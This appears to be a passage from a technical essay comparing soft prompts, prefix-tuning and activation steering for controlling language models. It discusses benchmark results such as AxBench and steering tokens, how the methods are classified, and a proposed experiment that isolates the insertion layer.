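|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | layer 0 | adds | yes | no | once | yes |
| Gradient-searched hard prompt | layer 0 | adds | yes | yes | once | unclear |
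| Soft prompt | layer 0 | adds | no | yes | once | unclear |
| Prefix-tuning | every layer | adds | no | yes | once | unclear |
| One-token steering | usually a middle layer | edits | no | no | once | disputed |
| Steering at every token | usually a middle layer | edits | no | no | at every token | disputed |

The soft prompt matches the written instruction in layer, positions and duration, but differs in text and fitting. Prefix-tuning also differs in layer. Steering one token matches the instruction only in fitting and duration, and steering every token matches it only in fitting.

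Each of the first five columns sorts the methods differently. The dividing line falls between hard and soft prompts in the text column, between soft prompts and prefix-tuning in the layer column, and between prefix-tuning and one-token steering in the positions column. Only the duration column separates the two forms of steering. The fitting column groups the three methods in the middle of the table together, and the written instruction with both forms of steering.

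### How researchers classify soft prompts

The original papers treat soft prompts as prompts. Lester and colleagues named their method prompt tuning, and the title of Li and Liang's paper describes prefix-tuning as optimising "continuous prompts". Lester and colleagues also call prompt tuning "parameter-efficient" in their title, which groups it with methods that train fewer parameters than retraining a whole model.

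Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, follow that second description. They compare ways of adapting a language model and place soft prompts under parameter-efficient fine-tuning, together with LoRA and with adapters, which are small trained modules inserted between layers. Prompting and steering are separate families. They rate each method on eight properties:

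| Property | Written prompt | Soft prompt | LoRA | Gradient-fitted steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | mixed | good | good | good |
| Generalisation | mixed | good | good | good |
| Specificity | mixed | mixed | mixed | good |
| Compute efficiency | good | good | good | mixed |
| Data efficiency | good | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| Composability | good | good | good | mixed |
| Usability | good | poor | poor | mixed |
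| Reversibility | good | good | good | good |

Specificity means changing the intended behaviour without affecting others, and composability means that several adaptations can be combined. Soft prompts receive the same rating as LoRA on every property, which supports the grouping. They match written prompts on four properties and gradient-fitted steering on four, so the ratings place them equally close to both. The ratings summarise earlier studies, and Ostermann and colleagues call them indicative rather than definitive.

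Their grouping fits poorly with their own account of how the methods work. They associate parameter-efficient fine-tuning with changing the weights and prompting with changing the input, but acknowledge that soft prompts do not change the weights. When they count papers on each kind of adaptation, they classify a paper as prompting if its abstract contains the word "prompt", which would include most papers on prompt tuning.

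Research on steering mostly groups soft prompts with context. Zhu and Zhu discuss fitted prefixes under prompt-based control, and Bao treats prefix-tuning as added context. Mishra and colleagues include soft prompts among techniques for finding prompts, but note that their theorem about text doesn't apply to soft prompts.

These labels conflict because they are based on different criteria. The grouping with LoRA reflects the need for training, the grouping with context reflects the added positions, and the exception in the theorem depends on whether text can produce the vectors.

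### Which criterion suits which purpose

The most useful criteria for explaining what happens inside the model are the positions that an intervention adds or edits and the layer where it enters, because these determine which terms of the attention calculation change. The belief account can predict how likely an answer is without explaining how the layers produce it, and Bigelow and colleagues leave open how models carry out belief updates.

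Stating what access someone needs requires two criteria, because finding an intervention and using it can take different permissions:

| Method | Access to find it | Access to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | send text and read answers | send text |
| Gradient-searched hard prompt | gradients through a model | send text |
| Soft prompt | gradients through the model | supply input embeddings |
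| Prefix-tuning | gradients through the model | write stored keys and values |
| Difference-in-means vector | read hidden states | write hidden states |

What someone needs to use an intervention depends on whether text can produce it, and what they need to find it depends largely on whether it was fitted. A user with only a chat window could search for a hard prompt on an open model and try it on a closed one, though Akar's transfer results suggest that the prompt would often fail there. For safety testing, Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting what text can make a model do separately from what access to its activations can make it do. Soft prompts need their own category in such a report because they require more access than text but no change to the later layers.

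Of the six criteria, duration best predicts side effects. On Qwen2.5-32B, a trained vector applied to every token destroyed nearly all arithmetic accuracy, while a trained vector applied to only four prompt tokens left most of it intact. The strength of the intervention also matters, but none of the six criteria includes it. Zhu and Zhu found that increasing the strength of full steering on OLMo 3 7B added few refusals and greatly reduced general ability. In the persona experiments, steering beyond a certain strength also destroyed the intended effect.

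Labels such as "steering" are too coarse for this purpose. Ostermann and colleagues rate difference-in-means steering good on specificity, partly because an earlier study found that it lowered scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU by only 2 to 4 per cent. That study and the arithmetic test used different vectors, behaviours and models, so both results can be correct, but a user could not tell from the label alone which to expect.

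The side effects of soft prompts are the hardest to predict. Soft prompts act once, which suggests mild side effects, but their vectors can lie far from any word's embedding, which could put the model into an off-distribution state. Testing the model's arithmetic and general knowledge with the soft prompt in place, as researchers already do for steering vectors, would show which factor matters more.

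## Comparing prompting with steering when both are fitted

Most comparisons of prompting with steering use written prompts that have not been fitted to the model. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers mainly compare steering methods with each other or with written prompts, and rarely with fine-tuning or parameter-efficient methods, a category in which Ostermann and colleagues include soft prompts. Studies that find prompting beats steering have therefore usually tested plain-English instructions.

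### How AxBench scores a method

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering on hundreds of concepts instead of a handful. The concepts come from GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma models, whose features have short, automatically generated labels such as "programming code contains syntactic errors". The paper samples 500 labels for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

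Each concept has 144 training examples. In 72 of them, GPT-4o mini answers an ordinary instruction and works the concept into its reply. The other 72 are answers that the Gemma model gave without any special request.

For the test, the steered model answers ten new instructions per concept, in up to 128 tokens each. The researchers try 14 strengths for each vector, pick the best one on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on the concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer with 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency gets 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5.

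The prompts took much less work. A language model wrote an instruction for the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's question. This step used no gradients, and a written prompt has no strength setting to tune.

Wu and colleagues also introduced a steering method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction w with two goals. The product w · h should be large only at the few tokens that express the concept, and adding w to the states, scaled by the average of the largest products, should make the example answers more probable. At test time, they add w at a constant strength, as with a difference-in-means vector.

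These are the scores on the two layer-20 sets. The last two rows come from *Steer Like the LLM*, whose PSR models learn to reproduce the changes that a written prompt makes in the hidden states.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, one layer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Constant vectors, all layers, trained on states | 0.783 | 1.053 |
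| PSR, all layers, trained on states | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The written prompt beat ReFT-r1 by 0.222 on the smaller model and 0.445 on the larger one. The best PSR model beat the prompt by 0.140 and 0.045, respectively, because it expressed the concept more strongly. On Gemma-2-2B, however, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

The insertion layer is probably not the main reason the prompt outperforms ReFT-r1. Wu and colleagues also retrained all the weights of Gemma-2-2B on the 72 answers with the concept, and the retrained model scored 0.714, slightly below the prompt. Retraining can change every layer, so it wasn't limited by where it could intervene. However, they had the resources to do this for only 20 of the 500 concepts.

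The prompt may have had better information, because its writer was told the concept the judge looks for, while a fitted vector has to recover it from 72 examples. The results on Gemma-2-9B fit this explanation. Apart from the written prompt, three methods in these studies scored above 1, and all three had access to a written instruction. Two are the all-layer methods in the table, which imitate prompted states. The third, *HyperSteer* (2025), trains a second network to produce a vector from a steering instruction, and it scored 1.091. No method that learned only from example answers scored above 0.905. The pattern does not hold on Gemma-2-2B, where one method that learned from examples alone scored 0.805.

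The choice of concepts also limits what we can conclude from the scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that autoencoder features are often very fine-grained, and that the benchmark samples its test instructions instead of designing them for each concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Such labels are easy to turn into instructions.

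### Steering summaries

Steering looks better in a comparison on summarisation. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used steering and prompting to control the sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity of summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They computed each difference-in-means vector from 100 pairs of texts that differ mainly in the property being controlled. For the prompts, they took a standard request for a summary and added a sentence encouraging or discouraging that property.

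The smallest Llama model, with about a billion weights, gave these averages on news articles:

| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Topical focus | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

At strength 1, steering had about the same effect as the prompt, and at strength 2 it had a far larger effect on sentiment and topic. On larger models, the two methods were about equal. The prompts hardly affected the quality of the summaries. Strong steering made the models invent facts that suited the desired property, and then repeat words associated with it.

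On AxBench, a difference-in-means vector scored less than a third as high as the written prompt. Here the same kind of vector matched or beat the prompt. Sentiment is a broad property of a text, which is probably easier to steer than a narrow concept. The scoring also differs. Braun and colleagues measure control and quality separately, so damaged text doesn't lower a strong vector's control score, but it does lower AxBench's harmonic mean.

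Combining the methods worked best at moderate strengths. On Gemma 12B, an encouraging or discouraging prompt plus steering at strength 0.5 moved sentiment about as far as steering alone did at 1.5.

### Five differences between a written prompt and a fitted vector

When ReFT-r1 loses to a written prompt on Gemma-2-2B, the two methods differ in at least five ways:

| | Written prompt | ReFT-r1 vector |
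|---|---|---|
| Insertion layer | layer 0 | layer 20 of 26 |
| Search method | a language model writes it | gradient descent, then the best of 14 strengths |
| Source of the target | the concept in words | 72 answers with the concept, 72 without |
| Free choices | about 1,800 bits for 100 tokens | 2,304 numbers and a strength |
| Where and when it acts | added tokens, read once | every token of question and answer |

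Whether prompting or steering scores higher, the difference could come from any of these rows or from several together. Studies that change only one row show that most of the rows can matter.

Whether steering beats prompting or hardly works at all can depend on how the vector is trained, even when the layer, loss and examples stay the same. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports results for three ways of training a vector at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B to make the example answers more probable. The vector trained at a fixed strength scored 0.072, the one trained at random strengths 0.663, and the one trained together with its strength 0.736. The written prompt scored 0.698.

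The loss matters too, but which loss works better varies by model. On Gemma-2-2B, the one-layer PSR model scored 0.618 when trained on answers and 0.367 when trained on the prompted states. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.667 when trained on answers and 0.900 when trained on the prompted states.

The effect of the number of free parameters is hard to separate from the effect of the layer. On Gemma-2-2B, with the state-matching loss in both cases, replacing one constant vector at layer 20 with one at each of the 26 layers raised the score from 0.311 to 0.783, but it also raised the number of free parameters from 2,304 to 59,904.

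AxBench tests steering at two layers of each model, but its scores can't isolate the effect of the insertion layer because each layer has its own 500 concepts, drawn from that layer's autoencoder. ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.509 at layer 20. The written prompt has no steering layer, yet its score rose from 0.698 on the layer-10 concepts to 0.731 on the layer-20 concepts. The layer-20 concepts may therefore be slightly easier to prompt for, and we can't tell how much harder or easier they are to steer towards.

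Duration has had the cleanest tests, because *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* and Zhu and Zhu both varied which tokens were steered while keeping the layer fixed. Neither study includes a soft prompt.

### The missing soft prompt

The AxBench scores for Gemma-2-2B fit into a table with four cells, one of which is empty:

| | Not fitted with gradients | Fitted with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens added at layer 0 | written prompt, 0.731 | soft prompt, no score |
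| Vector added at layer 20 | difference in means, 0.178 | ReFT-r1, 0.509 |

In the bottom row, fitting nearly triples the score. If fitting helped at all in the top row, a soft prompt would score above 0.731 and beat ReFT-r1 by a wide margin. This is a guess, since a soft prompt might also overfit 72 examples and score below the written prompt. Wu and colleagues tested full retraining, LoRA and LoReFT, but not prompt tuning, and nobody appears to have published an AxBench score for a soft prompt since.

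The nearest study, *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, uses a different benchmark. The researchers fitted one input embedding for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in French, in 10 to 50 words or in title case. They kept the model frozen and trained each embedding so that placing it after a question gave next-token probabilities closer to those the model produces when the question comes with a written instruction. They collected 50,000 questions for each behaviour. They then trained one more embedding to stand between two behaviours as a kind of "and".

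The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied all the constraints, in per cent, for combinations that played no part in training the "and" vector:

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Fitted embeddings | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Fitted embeddings and written instructions | 76.3 | 62.9 |
| LoRA adapters, merged | 44.8 | 17.6 |
| Difference-in-means steering | 0.5 | 0.1 |

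The fitted embeddings beat written instructions by about five points on this model. On Llama3-8B they scored slightly lower than instructions, at 67.0 against 67.8 for two behaviours and 39.5 against 40.2 for three. For single behaviours, the researchers report that they were as effective as instructions.

They credit part of the success to working in the input space, where behaviours combine more easily than in the activations. The comparison can't establish this, because only the input-space method was fitted. The embeddings were trained by gradient descent on 50,000 questions per behaviour, while the steering vectors are simple differences of means. AxBench has the opposite imbalance, since its fitted method acts on activations and its unfitted one on the input. The fitted embeddings also had a trained "and", and without it their score for three behaviours fell from 59.5 to 33.2. A fair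 comparison would use a vector fitted with the same loss at a middle layer, with its own trained "and".

### A test that changes only the layer

The placeholder identity suggests an experiment that would isolate the insertion layer. The design is a proposal, and the readings of its possible outcomes are inferences, because no published study seems to have run it. For Gemma-2-2B and one AxBench concept it could go as follows:

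1. Put four placeholder tokens, such as spaces, in front of every question.
2. Choose layer 0, 7, 13 or 20, which is the start, about a quarter, half and about three quarters of the way through the 26 layers. Add a trained vector δⱼ to the state of each placeholder j after that layer. This gives 4 × 2,304 = 9,216 numbers in every version.
3. Set every δⱼ to zero at the start, so that all four versions begin as exactly the same model.
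4. Fit the vectors with the same loss, −Σₜ log p(yₜ | question, placeholders, earlier answer tokens), on the same 72 examples.
5. Give each version the same number of attempts at finding a good learning rate, measured relative to the typical length of the states at that layer. One absolute learning rate would favour some layers over others, because the size of the states varies with depth.
6. Score each version on new instructions, and measure arithmetic and general knowledge with the vectors in place.

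The version at layer 0 is prompt tuning, because a placeholder embedding plus δⱼ can be any vector. The versions at later layers are activation steering by the usual definition. The important comparison is between the four fitted versions, though a written prompt could be a reference point.

The placeholders come before the question, so in every version their keys and values are the same whatever the question is. The versions differ in how many layers use fitted keys and values. With the vectors at layer 0, all 26 layers do. At layer 13, only the last 13 do, and the first 13 use those of ordinary spaces. At layer 20, only the last six do. But a vector at layer 13 can put a placeholder into a state that no embedding would lead to. Neither the layer 0 version nor the layer 13 version can do everything the other can, so we can't tell from theory alone which should work better.

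Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, ran something close to this. They fitted one vector per sentence so that GPT-2, in its smallest version with 12 layers, would reproduce the sentence word for word, and they tried several insertion points with the same loss. The scores are BLEU, where 100 means a perfect copy:

| Insertion point | Tokens that receive the vector | BLEU |
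|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | all | 33.99 |
| Layer 6, after attention | all | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | first only | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | all | 100.0 |
| Just before the output matrix | all | 6.72 |

Subramani and colleagues suspect that the embedding layer does badly because it captures only low-level information. But the version in the first row adds one vector to every token, including the words of the sentence itself, whereas a soft prompt of length one would add a vector only to the first token. Reciting a sentence is also an unusual task, and GPT-2 is small. Lester and colleagues found that fitted embeddings caught up with full retraining only in their largest model, so the embedding layer's disadvantage might shrink in larger models.

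The proposed sweep could come out in several ways.

If all layers score about the same, the insertion layer would matter little for this kind of task, and the published gaps between prompting and steering would have to come from the search method, the data, the number of parameters or the duration. Showing this convincingly would require comparing the layers on each of many concepts, since the noise of a judge with three grades could hide a small average difference.

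If a middle layer works best, the result would agree with Subramani and colleagues but leave two explanations open. Good vectors may not exist at layer 0, or gradient descent may fail to find them because their effect has to pass through more layers. One could check by taking the vectors that worked at layer 13 and searching for embeddings that put the placeholders into the same states at that layer, with a squared-distance loss like Akar's. If the search finds embeddings that produce the same behaviour, the training at layer 0 had missed them. If it fails, the question stays open, because it could have missed them too.

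If vectors fitted at layer 0 work better than vectors fitted at later layers, the early layers would be doing something useful with them, as they do with words. It would then be hard to keep claiming that steering is more effective because it acts directly on the model's internal states.

**The side effects differ even though the scores are equal.** In Turner and colleagues' wedding experiment, adding the effect of the word "wedding" at layer 16 harmed predictions on unrelated text less than adding the word itself. If fitted vectors behave the same way, a later layer would be the better choice because it does less of this harm, which the concept score doesn't measure.

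The best layer might also differ between concepts, as Billa found for ordinary steering vectors. The average over all concepts would then describe few of them. Choosing a layer for each concept would become part of the fitting, and every method would get the same number of attempts.

The sweep leaves out the most common form of steering, which adds the same vector at every token. Repeating the sweep with this form, at the same four layers, would separate the effect of the layer from that of duration. The single vector has 2,304 parameters, so the placeholders would have to share one δ for the parameter counts to match.

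### Targets that exist only as examples

AxBench starts from a phrase, which is already most of a prompt. If an organisation instead had 72 letters approved by its best editor, and the editor couldn't say what they had in common, someone would have to work out the rule before writing a prompt. The organisation could paste the letters into the context, or ask a language model to describe them and use the description as the prompt. A test of the second method would partly measure how good the description is, so a poor score would show little about what prompting can do.

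In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, the soft prompt came far closer to its teacher model than the few written instructions tried in its place.

Several of the strongest fitted methods also need a written instruction for training. A state-matching PSR model is trained to imitate the states of a prompted run, and the steering tokens are trained to match its probabilities. Without an instruction, both can be trained only on the example answers. This lowered scores on AxBench, where the all-layer PSR models scored 0.690 and 0.827 when trained on answers and 0.871 and 1.120 when trained on prompted states. The models that scored higher than the written prompt had therefore been trained on runs that included it.

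When only examples are available, the natural candidates are a soft prompt and a fitted vector, both trained with the same loss. They differ in where the fitted numbers enter the model, how many there are and how long they act. The sweep described above would measure the effect of where they enter. Describing the result as a contest between prompting and steering wouldn't be informative, because the version at layer 0 counts as both.

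The main danger is memorising. A vector of 768 numbers made GPT-2 reproduce individual sentences almost perfectly, so 9,216 numbers could store a good deal about 72 letters without capturing why the editor approved of them. Scores on the training examples therefore can't show whether the method has learned the editor's rule. New letters on similar subjects are a better test, and the best test would use new subjects, where matching the topics of the training letters would no longer give the same results as following the rule.

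It would also help to repeat the fitting with 5, 10, 20 and 72 examples. Methods with many parameters might get worse faster as the number of examples falls than difference in means, which only averages. Subramani and colleagues saw something similar when they converted restaurant reviews from negative to positive and back. They averaged the vectors fitted to 100 sentences of each kind and added the difference between the two averages. The results remained competitive with as few as 10 sentences of each kind. But sentiment is one of the easiest properties to steer, and an editor's taste may need many more examples. Difference in means also needs letters that the editor rejected, which the organisation may not have kept.

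### Which questions still make sense

Once prompts can be fitted, whether prompting or steering is stronger depends on how many vectors the prompt has, how many examples it was trained on and how well the training went. An experimenter can improve either method by putting more effort into it. For the same reason, the score of a written prompt isn't an upper limit on what prompting can achieve, because it reflects only one way of writing prompts.

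Some supposed advantages also no longer distinguish the two methods when both are fitted. Users can adjust the strength of a steering vector, but they can also adjust the strength of a soft prompt by feeding the model e + αδⱼ instead of e + δⱼ. This adjustment is less natural than the usual one because the effect of an intermediate α depends on the choice of placeholder e. People can read a written prompt and try it on another model, but neither advantage carries over to a soft prompt, so neither should count in favour of prompting in a comparison that uses fitted prompts.

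Questions about what a method needs and what it breaks do still have answers, and they apply to any intervention, whatever its name.

Most people who use a model through a company's service can neither supply embeddings nor change its hidden states. Anyone comparing fitted methods with a written prompt should therefore specify whom the comparison is for, since readers may be unable to use a fitted method even if it performs best.

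A written prompt needs no examples if someone can describe the target. *HyperSteer* tests methods on concepts that have no training examples, and the written prompt was the only AxBench method that could be included. Braun and colleagues used 100 pairs of texts per vector, ReFT-r1 uses 144 examples, and the steering tokens used 50,000 questions per behaviour. Scores are therefore of little help in choosing a method unless the number of examples is also reported.

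Prompts and steering vectors harm different aspects of a model's performance to different degrees, and researchers can measure this harm in the same way for both. Zhu and Zhu note that in earlier comparisons on inserting concepts, prompting could balance control and text quality better than steering. It is unknown whether this extends to soft prompts. The most useful comparison would tune both methods until the model expresses the concept equally often with each, then test its arithmetic, knowledge and fluency.

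*Resistance to the user.* When a user asks the model to avoid the concept, written prompts lose their effect more easily than vectors added at every token. A soft prompt occupies a few positions in the context, as an instruction does, so a long conversation could dilute it. But its keys can attract more attention than those of any real word, so it might keep its effect better than a written prompt. Testing soft prompts with the same requests that *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* used against prompts and vectors would show which effect is larger.

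Fitted methods should be tested for transfer to new questions, new subjects and, where the vector sizes allow it, other models. Soft prompts and steering vectors can only be applied to models whose states have the same length as the vectors, whereas anyone can try a text prompt on any model.

The resources needed at inference rarely determine the choice between prompting and steering. *On representation steering* estimates that, in a 4,096-token context, a 100-token prompt adds about 2.5 per cent to the memory for keys and values, and a steering vector about 0.02 per cent. The prompt's share shrinks as the context gets longer. A soft prompt of four vectors would take up about 0.1 per cent of the same context, so its main computational demand is training.
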